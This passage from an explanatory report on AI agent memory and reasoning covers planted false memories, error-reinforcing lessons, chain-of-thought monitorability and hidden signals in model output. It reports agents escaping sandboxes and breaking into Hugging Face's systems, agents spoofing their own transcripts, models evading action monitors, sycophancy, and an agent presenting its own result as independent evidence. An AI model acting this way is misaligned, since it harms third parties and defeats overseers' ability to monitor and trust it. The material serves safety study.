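A stricter search does not solve this either. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine similarity from 0 to 0.6, irrelevant use fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%, because the search no longer returned those memories. The best instruction they tested told the model to judge each memory's relevance and never treat the user's opinions as facts.

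Some of these effects are easier to predict than others. Someone who reads that the user considers himself a brilliant investor might expect the assistant to flatter his next investment idea, but would probably not expect the nursing course to come up in an answer about a headache.

### False memories planted through documents

An attacker can also use memory to influence an agent long after the first contact. The attacker hides instructions in a document or web page. When the user asks the agent to read it, the agent stores a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The memory remains in later conversations, even though the document is no longer there.

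*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured this attack on six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some false memories were meant to change what the assistant said, and others what it did with tools. The paper tested each step separately, so even a model that rarely stored a false memory went through the later tests. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the six models. A related request is one on the same topic as the false memory.

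| Step | Aimed at what it says | Aimed at what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Written, when the model manages its own memory | 64.2–99.8% | 6.5–97.0% |
| Written, when a separate program manages memory | 13.6–86.4% | 5.5–82.5% |
| Retrieved for a related request | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Retrieved for an unrelated request | 3–8% | 13–18% |
| Acted on once retrieved, related request | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| Acted on once retrieved, unrelated request | 0–6% | 6–17% |

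The models differed most in how often they stored false memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of those meant to change its actions, but once such a memory was in its context, the model acted on it in 60% of related requests. Much of its protection therefore came from not storing the memory. The software also affected storage. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools the way Claude's or Gemini's products do.

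Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that, on related requests, memories meant to change what the assistant says succeed end to end 41.0–73.9% of the time, while those meant to change what it does succeed 3.0–66.0% of the time. On unrelated requests, neither kind succeeded more than 5% of the time.

Adding instructions to the system message weakened the attack but did not reliably stop it. The most effective instructions cut the rate at which models stored false memories aimed at speech to 6.2% or less for every model. When the researchers adapted the attack to that defence, the rate for Kimi-K2.6 rose back to 64.6%.

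A planted memory can influence an assistant overtly. Anyone who reads in the memory file that the user prefers a certain brand can predict what the assistant will recommend, but they can't tell from the text that the user never stated that preference. Testing the assistant may not reveal the false memory either, because it rarely has any effect until someone makes a request on the same topic.

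## What do reflections and recorded lessons do to later behaviour?

An agent can also store a false memory by drawing the wrong conclusion from its own work. Many agents write a short lesson after a task, such as "check the full order history, not only recent orders", and read it before later tasks. These lessons often help, but each is shorter and more general than the record it came from, so the agent may keep following it even when the evidence behind it is out of date or gone.

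### Reflexion: learning from a failed attempt

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built an influential early version, in which an agent retries the same task with its own written criticism in the context. The loop has four steps:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. This can be a simple rule, a set of software tests or another call to a language model.
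3. If the attempt failed, a model reads the transcript, the score and any earlier reflections, then writes what went wrong and what to do next time.
4. The harness adds this reflection to the context for the next attempt. It usually keeps only the latest one to three.

In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, an agent that reflected on its attempts completed 130 of 134 tasks across a dozen rounds of retries. An agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after about six rounds. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0% with reflection. Current models have long passed these scores, but some of the comparisons are still useful. In a question-answering test, for example, adding a reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than adding only the transcript of the last attempt.

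Reflection helped only when the feedback was good. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with tests and reflections. With reflections but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it could not detect when its code was already correct and kept making harmful edits. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below GPT-4's 80.1%. The model wrote its own tests, and 16.3% of the solutions that passed them were wrong.

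A reflection can also help when its explanation is wrong. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then walked to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have found the lamp before the mug, and mentioned that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went to desk 1, picked up the mug first, and succeeded. Knowing the location probably helped, while the advice about order was unnecessary and the agent ignored it. If the harness had saved only "find the lamp first" for use in other rooms, it would have kept the unnecessary advice and lost the detail that probably helped.

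### From many observations to a few conclusions

Reflexion's lessons concern one task, which the agent immediately tries again. The simulated characters in *Generative Agents* drew broader conclusions about themselves and each other. The harness started a reflection when the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day. It gave the model the 100 latest records and asked for the three most salient questions that could be answered from them, such as what a character called Klaus was passionate about. It searched the character's memory with each question and asked the model for five insights, listing the record numbers that supported each one.

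The harness stored each insight as a new memory with pointers to its evidence. Later reflections could build on earlier ones, so a general conclusion might rest on several layers of inference. The paper illustrates the benefit with Klaus, an agent who was asked whom he would spend an hour with. Without reflections, he chose Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed in the dormitory, but with them he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

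In a more practical example from Du, a user corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the agent concludes that she prefers day/month/year. That is a reasonable guess, but all three corrections might have been for one British client. Du calls this step from events to general rules fragile and hard to validate.

### Reusable lessons and playbooks

Newer systems carry lessons from one task to different ones. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a model judge whether each attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The model then wrote up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. It drew strategies from successful attempts and warnings from failed ones. Before a new task, the harness found the most similar past task and put its lessons in the system message.

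The table shows success rates on WebArena, a set of 684 tasks on simulated websites.

| Model | No memory | With ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |

In one task, the agent had to find the date of the user's first purchase. Without memory, it looked only at recent orders and gave the wrong date. With a lesson from an earlier task, it opened the full history and found the right date. The lesson's influence is overt, since anyone who read it could predict the extra step.

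The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, so the model must sometimes have explained a failed attempt as if it had succeeded. These errors did surprisingly little damage, since success rates stayed similar when the researchers simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate. Success on the shopping tasks rose from 39.0% to 49.7% with lessons from one past task, but was only 44.4% with lessons from four.

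*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collects lessons in a longer document called a playbook. One model call attempts a task, a second extracts lessons from the result, and a third turns them into short entries. Ordinary code then merges the entries into the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, which record how often the model marked it helpful or harmful.

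The method adds and edits individual entries because rewriting the whole document can destroy it. In an earlier system that rewrote the whole document each time, the stored lessons had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model cut the lessons to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no lessons.

On AppWorld, which tests agents on simulated apps such as email, a playbook of lessons raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. The score still reached 57.2% when the model that extracted the lessons did not see the correct answers, because error messages from the agent's code provided reliable feedback. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also revises the procedure that builds the playbook. Its playbooks ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task.

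### How a temporary outage becomes a rule

Suppose the mail assistant looks up contracts in a company database. One morning the database is down for twenty minutes of maintenance. The assistant tries it three times, and each time gets an error message saying that service will resume at 10:30. It gives up and writes a lesson: "The contract database is unreliable. Use the copies in the shared folder instead."

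The lesson omits the date, the reason for the failure and the time the failure would end, all of which are in the transcript. Asking for general lessons makes such omissions more likely. ReasoningBank's instructions, for example, are to write insights that are not tied to a specific website or request. This is sensible if the aim is to help with new tasks, but the details that make a lesson specific are often the ones that would show when it has expired.

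By the afternoon the database works again, but the assistant reads its lesson and goes to the folder. The copies there are usually good enough, so its tasks succeed. The mistake can now last for several reasons:

- The assistant rarely sees the database working. If it still tries the database on 2% of tasks, it will take 50 tasks on average to find out that the service is back.
- Each success with the folder seems to support the lesson. In a playbook with counters, the model might mark the entry as helpful every time.
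- The new transcripts show the assistant finding contracts in the folder. A later reflection could turn them into a second lesson, "The shared folder is the best source for contracts", which doesn't mention the database at all.

Months later, the assistant takes an old version of a contract from the folder and sends it to a customer. A person reading the lessons could have predicted that the assistant would use the folder, but could not have known that the rule came from twenty minutes of maintenance. A narrower lesson, such as "On 4 March the database was down until 10:30; if this happens again, wait and retry", would have done much less harm.

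Lessons from success carry a similar risk. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent can take a skill from one successful run and repeat it where it no longer fits.

### Errors that survive deletion

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call the process behind the second lesson "error reproduction" in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. A wrong lesson shapes what the agent does, the harness stores the resulting transcript, and a model draws the same wrong lesson from that transcript. Deleting the original lesson leaves the transcript and the lessons drawn from it in place.

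The researchers tested four kinds of memory on household chores, online shopping and simple science experiments. They used three open-weight models, which gave nine combinations of model and task. Each agent practised for ten rounds, then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. The table shows the average success rates.

| What the harness kept | Average success |
|---|---|
| Past transcripts and their outcomes | 53.5% |
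| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Transcripts and outcomes, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

In the last design, which the paper calls Anti-Persistence, the agent retrieves old transcripts when a new task arrives. It either reads them directly or has a model write guidance from them, depending on what worked on similar tasks. The harness discards the guidance after the task. In the outage example, the model would see the original error message and any later evidence that the database worked each time it wrote new guidance.

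A more direct test used the same method but varied whether the harness kept the guidance for later tasks. Discarding it was better in all four comparisons. With Llama 4 Scout, success on household chores was 54.7% when the harness discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is stronger on these tasks, the gap was smaller, at 96.0% against 92.7%.

These results show that keeping lessons can hurt, but they do not prove that error reproduction is the main reason. Wang and colleagues found that lessons associated with failure tended to precede other such lessons, which they present only as consistent with their explanation. Stored lessons might also hurt in simpler ways, such as taking up space or distracting a weak model.

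### Agents copy what they retrieve

Keeping transcripts instead of lessons does not solve the problem by itself. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that retrieve past tasks and their answers as examples. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, even when the stored answer was wrong.

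The study compared four rules for adding to memory. Each agent started with the same 100 or 180 examples, then worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

| What the harness added to memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
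| Attempts that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents did worse when they stored every attempt than when they stored nothing new, and the difference was clear in two of the three tasks. To test whether wrong examples caused the damage, the researchers reran the driving agent with the same retrieved tasks but replaced its stored answers with correct ones. Its performance improved immediately. When the agent stored every attempt, the gap between the original and corrected runs grew over time, as expected if errors were causing further errors.

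Deleting examples that had repeatedly led to poor results helped only when those results were judged reliably. When the results were checked against correct answers, deletion raised the score on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a model judged the results instead, the score fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because the model sometimes deleted useful examples.

A difference in labelling probably explains why these findings seem to conflict with the good results for transcripts in the test by Wang and colleagues. The harness in that test stored the outcome of each attempt beside it, so the agent could recognise failures and learn what to avoid. Xiong and colleagues gave the agent past answers as examples to follow, without labelling their outcomes.

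### When an agent does better without memory

Ding and colleagues treat cases where memory makes an agent perform worse as a distinct pattern, which they call the "baseline-beats-memory finding". Several studies in this section contain examples.

| Task | Model | Memory method | Without | With | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | Llama 4 Scout | ExpeL, which extracts rules from past attempts | 29.3% | 7.2% | Wang and colleagues |
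| Online shopping | Gemma 4 31B | ExpeL | 43.3% | 38.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| Science experiments | Llama 4 Scout | Transcripts and lessons | 9.4% | 7.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| Websites | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Routines from successful attempts | 41.7% | 40.8% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Labelling financial documents | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Playbook built without correct answers | 70.7% | 67.3% | Zhang and colleagues |

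Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, and memory usually helped. Across the nine combinations tested by Wang and colleagues, an agent averaged about 41% with no memory and 49.0% with stored lessons. Memory tended to lower scores when the model was weaker or the feedback was poor. On the financial documents, for example, the same playbook method raised the score to 76.7% when the agent could see the correct answers.

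An operator therefore can't assume that a memory feature will help just because it helped elsewhere. The agent has to be tested on the operator's own tasks, with and without the feature. The test also needs to continue after the memory has filled up, because a memory that helps in the first week may contain many more mistakes by the tenth week.

### One result presented as two

A correct stored result can still mislead if the agent misrepresents where it came from. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that helps engineers decide whether a new project, such as a solar farm or data centre, can safely connect to a power grid. The agent runs simulations and saves the results, and the harness adds relevant ones to the system message on later calls.

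During development, the model sometimes presented a result from earlier in the same session as a "historical study" or "past analysis". An engineer could then think that an independent study agreed with the new simulation, when both results came from the same conversation. If the earlier run used a wrong setting, the agent would cite its own mistake as confirmation.

Shamseldein labelled the stored entries as coming from earlier simulations in the current session, not as independent historical data. The agent also has instructions to prefer fresh simulations and to cite stored results only as a supplement. The paper reports the label as a fix, but its ablation tests cover two other safeguards, so the size of its effect is unclear. Grid-Mind also keeps results across sessions and can retrieve older ones, and the label would be false if the harness applied it to those.

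Lessons can also seem to support each other independently when they share a source. In the outage example, the two lessons about the database and the folder seem to agree, and a model might treat them as separate evidence even though both come from the same twenty minutes.

### Reading and editing lessons

The main advantage of written lessons over further training is that people can read and change them. Shinn and colleagues suggest monitoring an agent's reflections to check its intentions before it uses a tool. Zhang and colleagues note that an expert can remove a playbook entry that is wrong or out of date, or that the law requires the operator to delete. If the mail assistant had learned to avoid the database through training, its developers would have no sentence to delete, so they would have to train the model again and check what else had changed.

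An overseer can also test a written lesson by deleting it and running the agent again, as researchers did with the shopping agents' advice about the next page. These checks are harder with a large store. The longest playbook in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* is 86,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and an agent may revise it after every task. An overseer also can't tell whether an entry is true just by reading it, so she needs a record of the attempt it came from. ReasoningBank stores the original transcript with each set of lessons, so she could look up the outage and see the error message. If the harness had kept only the lesson, she would have to try the database herself.

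She would also have to search for related lessons. Deleting "The contract database is unreliable" would leave the advice about the shared folder in place, and the assistant would probably go on using the folder. Automatic maintenance may also miss related lessons. Wang and colleagues tested AutoRefine, which scores and prunes stored lessons, and it did better than an ordinary store of lessons in only one of six comparisons. AutoRefine also wrote and retrieved lessons differently, so pruning may not explain the result.

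Temporary guidance avoids a growing file of old rules, but it leaves an overseer without a lasting list of lessons to read or correct. The advice that shaped an action disappears when the task ends, so an overseer can find out why the assistant used the shared folder on a given day only if the harness logged the guidance before discarding it.

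## How much of an agent's reasoning does its scratchpad show?

The reasoning an agent writes before an answer can disappear after use. While it lasts, it is often the best available evidence of why the agent acted as it did. But a model can use information it never mentions and do some of its reasoning without writing anything. The amount of reasoning models can do without writing grew sharply in 2026.

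### Reasoning text and notes

A scratchpad can be either reasoning text, also called a chain of thought (CoT), or notes and task lists kept in files. Reasoning text mainly affects the answer or tool call that follows it, while notes and task lists mainly affect later calls.

Suppose a user asks the mail assistant to send a contract to Priya, but the user has two colleagues with that name. In its reasoning, the assistant picks the Priya in the legal department because the contract is marked for legal review. It sends the email and ticks off "send contract to Priya" in its task list. Someone who read only the task list would not know that the assistant had to choose.

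| What can happen between turns | Reasoning text | Notes and task lists in files |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The harness sends it back on later calls | The file stays until someone edits or deletes it |
| Dropped | The harness or provider removes it, often when the user sends a new message | The agent overwrites the file or never opens it again |
| Summarised | The provider shows the developer a shorter version | Compaction shortens the copy in the transcript but leaves the file alone |
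| Hidden | The provider encrypts it or does not return it | Uncommon, since anyone with access to the folder can read the file |

Providers handle reasoning text differently, and the handling also varies by model. According to Anthropic's 2025 developer documentation, the harness had to send Claude's reasoning back unchanged while Claude was working through a series of tool calls. With the earlier Claude 4 models, that reasoning was dropped from the context when the user started a new turn. Starting with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, reasoning from earlier turns stayed in the context by default. Developers usually saw a summary written by a separate model, while the full text was sent encrypted.

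OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning of its main models from developers, who can ask for a summary instead. A harness such as Codex can send the encrypted original back on later calls without being able to read it. People who run an open-weight model such as Qwen3 can read all of its reasoning, although Qwen3's standard prompt format removes reasoning from earlier turns.

One argument for keeping raw reasoning private is that publishing it would give developers an incentive to train models to write more presentable reasoning. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a brief from an industry group of AI developers, declines to recommend public disclosure. If the reasoning stays private, an operator who wants to check it has to rely on a summary or on the provider's own monitoring.

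Dropping the reasoning also affects later explanations. If the user asks the next day why the contract went to the legal department, the model may have only the request and the sent email in its context. It can give a plausible reason, but it has no record of the original one. An overseer therefore needs to know whether the model wrote an explanation when it acted or in a later call.

### Why long reasoning has to be written

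Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes each token through a fixed number of layers in order. A layer can use results that lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but it cannot send its own results back down. A longer prompt therefore lets the model do more work in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps. The model has to write a token to feed a result from the top layer back into the bottom one.

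For a model with L layers, the longest possible chain of dependent steps is roughly:

before the first written token: L

over T written tokens: L × T

Suppose a model has 100 layers and a problem needs 5,000 steps, each depending on the one before. If every step takes at least one layer, the model has to write at least 50 tokens along the way, and those tokens have to carry some of the intermediate results. An overseer who reads them may be able to see how the work is going.

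This argument depends on the architecture. A network that could feed its internal results back to its lower layers without turning them into text could reason at length without leaving any readable record. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* uses the term "opaque serial depth" for the amount of sequential work a model can do without writing it down. It proposes that companies have outside evaluators verify reports of this depth for all their near-frontier models, including research prototypes they never release.

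The formula gives a limit on how much work a model can do without writing, but it does not guarantee that a person can understand what the model writes. The limit is measured in layers, and a step that takes a student several minutes might take a model only a few layers, especially if it learned a shortcut in training. Models can therefore solve harder problems without writing even if their architecture stays the same.

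### Early tests of faithfulness

Reasoning text is faithful if it accurately reflects what led the model to its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct choice was always "(A)". The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, became more likely to choose (A) on the next question, even when it was wrong. Their explanations supported the choice without mentioning the pattern. Across 13 sets of reasoning problems, biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36%.

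The model's explanation does not reveal this subtle influence. If sixty routine emails make the mail assistant careless about the sixty-first, the assistant may likewise write a sensible reason for sending it.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on the part they edited. How much models relied on their written reasoning varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models relied on it less.

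Models trained to reason at length did not solve the problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. They measured:

faithfulness = answers that changed because of the hint and mentioned it / all answers that changed because of the hint

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

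These models are now old, and researchers disagree about how to interpret such tests. A 2026 paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a model might use the hint to decide which answer to check first, then accurately describe that check. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, also from 2026, examines how much the results depend on the classifier that judges the text.

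Where and how a hint is delivered also matters, as *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports. An agent receives cues through its system message, memories, tool results and earlier turns, so a faithfulness rate measured with hints in a user's question may not apply to a hint in a memory file.

A model that often hides hints may also rarely follow them. The forum post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* separates the two tendencies and finds no correlation between them. The risk to an overseer is their product:

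P(unmentioned influence) = P(follows the cue) × P(does not mention it, given that it follows it)

Suppose one model follows a bad cue 40% of the time and doesn't mention it in 10% of those cases, while another follows it 10% of the time and doesn't mention it in 60% of those cases. The first model follows the cue without mentioning it in 4% of all cases, and the second in 6%. A faithfulness score alone would exaggerate the difference between them.

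### What models can now do without writing

Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated how hard a maths problem a model can solve without written steps, measuring difficulty by how long the problem takes a person. Claude Opus 4.5 solved problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes half the time. The length of problem that models could solve at this rate had been doubling every nine months.

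The UK AI Security Institute found a much larger jump a year later. Its report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to the institute's estimates for maths, given in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems without writing out its work that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

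On Greenblatt's trend, models would have reached 6 to 7 minutes by September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, and would not have reached 40 minutes until around August 2028. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different problems and standards for success. Still, a nearly sevenfold increase over earlier models is too large to dismiss as a small difference in method.

Maths problems are a convenient test because they have clear answers and known difficulty. They show what a model can work out without writing, but an agent at work may still write out steps it could have done silently. According to *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, models often do this, probably as a habit from training. The habit helps overseers, but it could disappear if developers train models in a way that rewards getting past a monitor.

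Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. OpenAI says that it did not intend this change and that the reasoning has not moved into a hidden layer. It also disputes a report in The Information that a new technique for improving the model's performance may have made its reasoning less transparent.

Models' control over this text has also changed. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described it as weak in March 2026, but models have since become better at leaving out content when told to.

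### The case that reasoning text is still useful

People who defend reading an agent's reasoning do not usually claim that the reasoning is complete. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025), with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and UK AISI, describes this kind of monitoring as imperfect and possibly fragile, but recommends using it alongside other safety methods because it can reveal an intention to misbehave.

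The main experimental support comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used three kinds of test. In the first, the researchers changed the agent's input, and the monitor had to detect how this affected the agent. In the second, the monitor had to identify how the agent solved a problem. In the third, the monitor had to detect a property of the result, such as whether the agent completed a secret harmful task alongside its normal work. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

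These scores depend on knowing what the agent really did. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open problem*, a forum post, argues that evaluation remains unsolved partly because researchers often have to infer the agent's actions from rough rules. If they wrongly label a harmless run as harmful, a monitor that judges it correctly loses points.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes, the restricted environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later conclusion that its current system for monitoring reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weaker evidence than a live detection because OpenAI was judging its own system after the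 event.

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, could not run the main model again, so they had to rely mainly on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to alter those transcripts. METR found small-scale spoofing in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better attempts that it had missed.

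Taylor, lead author of the institute's December report, gave his personal view in a forum post when *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier report he wrote with Heitmann and colleagues, came out in May 2026. He wrote that overseers could usually catch an AI that deliberately did something bad, for example by reading its reasoning. According to 凤凰网, the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

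### The case that it is losing its value

The opposing case rests largely on how models are changing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models solve more problems without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to architecture have the same effect. Better prediction is one of the main aims of that training, so models will likely need to write less as they improve. OpenAI expects this improvement to make models harder to monitor through their reasoning, although it calls its measures imperfect proxies.

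Other developers report similar changes. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessor, and OpenAI found that monitorability declined significantly with Astra. OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. But when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records, their reasoning remained transparent.

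Monitors can also miss misconduct. UK AISI used one to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the results as a lower bound because the monitor may have missed some attempts. In one case, a model was given a cybersecurity test that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert that did not depend on what the model wrote.

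A scratchpad is also harder to interpret when the model knows it may be monitored. In the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its reasoning. The institute could count these cases because the models wrote these thoughts down. If a later model stops mentioning evaluations, its scratchpad alone won't show whether it has stopped considering them.

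Watching an agent's actions does not fully replace reading its reasoning. The institute also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. One of the models was a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions.

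### Which actions need written reasoning?

Many of the same people are on both sides of this debate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that monitoring models' reasoning will keep getting harder. He also co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on the subject, including an outside evaluation by UK AISI.

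They disagree mainly about how much harmful behaviour still requires an agent to write out its reasoning. If the mail assistant sends a contract to the wrong Priya, the decision takes one easy step, and no architecture would force the assistant to write it down. Leaking many documents over several weeks without attracting attention would take much more work, so the agent would probably have to reason about it in writing and record its progress somewhere. The evidence for monitoring is strongest for harms like this, but the jump from 6 to 40 minutes means some plans that once needed written steps may no longer need them.

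*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* found that whether an agent needs to write out its reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. A safety argument that holds for one model may therefore fail after an upgrade, even if the agent's work stays the same. Where the provider allows it, the operator can test for this need by turning reasoning off and checking which of the agent's real tasks the model can still complete.

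Operators can also get more visible reasoning by having a smaller model reason for longer. Guan and colleagues found that such a model can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power overall. Monitoring also improved when they asked the agent follow-up questions and gave the monitor the agent's new reasoning. The harness should ask any questions about why the agent acted before it drops the original reasoning.

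## Can stored text carry influence that a reader cannot see?

A model's reasoning can leave out information that shaped its answer, and its output can carry traces of information unrelated to the subject of the text. Researchers can recover these traces with statistics. There is good evidence that the traces can change a model that trains on the text, but much less evidence that they change a model that only reads it, as happens in ordinary agent memory.

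### How a trace gets into unrelated text

The rule against outside email may have slightly influenced which reference numbers the mail assistant made up, because every token's probability depends on the whole context. Nobody could tell by looking at the list, but someone who has the model can calculate the list's probability with and without the rule.

Bhardwaj and colleagues used this kind of comparison to work out which password a model had in its context. For each candidate context c, they scored a list of T tokens by its average log probability:

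score(c) = (1/T) × Σ log P(token t | c, earlier tokens)

They added up each candidate password's scores across several lists and chose the one with the highest total. Suppose each list is 1.5 times as probable under the right password as under a particular wrong one. A single list is weak evidence, but 20 lists favour the right password by 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1.

### Recovering a PIN from random numbers

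In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was given a four-digit PIN in its system message, told not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers. The experiment used four PINs and a control with no PIN, with 50 lists collected in each of the five conditions. The correct condition could be identified from a single list 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Direct copying explains little of this, since only about 2% of the lists contained the PIN. Accuracy stayed above 73% when the researchers removed every list that contained the PIN, its digits in a different order, or a number that differed from it by one digit.

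They then tried to find the PIN among all 10,000 possibilities, using about 20 filtered lists for each one. They recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, and another 12 were among the top five candidates.

Telling the model to hide the PIN more carefully reduced the leak but did not stop it. The table shows how often one list identified the right condition in a separate run.

| Instruction in the system message | Correct identification |
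|---|---|
| Do not reveal the password | 79.2% |
| Do not let the password affect the numbers | 60.0% |
| Act as if there is no password | 50.4% |
| The output will be audited for leaks | 44.0% |
| Chance | 20.0% |

The method requires the model's weights and the rest of the prompt, or something close to it. The researchers tested only small models, and the leak was weaker in two of them. In a test with seven conditions, where chance was 14.3%, the method identified the right condition from a single list 68.6% of the time with Qwen3-8B, 59.1% with Phi-3.5-Mini and 44.3% with OLMo-2-7B. The trace is also specific to the model that wrote the text. When Phi and OLMo scored Qwen's lists, both were far less accurate than Qwen.

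The output also has to vary to carry a hidden influence. When the researchers asked for whole numbers from 1 to 10, the model produced nearly the same list in every condition, and accuracy fell to chance. Many of an agent's tool calls have only one sensible form, so they probably carry little trace of anything else. A prose note can be worded in many equally good ways, so it may carry more, but the researchers tested only numbers.

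An operator who publishes an open-weight agent's output therefore has good reason to keep passwords out of the agent's context. For agent memory, the experiment shows only that a trace can exist.

### Subliminal learning

A trace can change behaviour when a model trains on the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, tested this in four steps:

1. They gave a model a trait, for example by telling it that it loved owls. This model was the teacher.
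2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
3. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers in the right format.
4. They trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction about owls.

With GPT-4.1, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also occurred with code and written reasoning about maths problems. Students of a misaligned teacher, one that gave harmful answers, became misaligned too, even though the researchers had filtered out the bad reasoning.

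Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and found no sign of the traits. Other language models could not reliably detect the traits either, whether they were asked to classify the data or given examples of it in their context.

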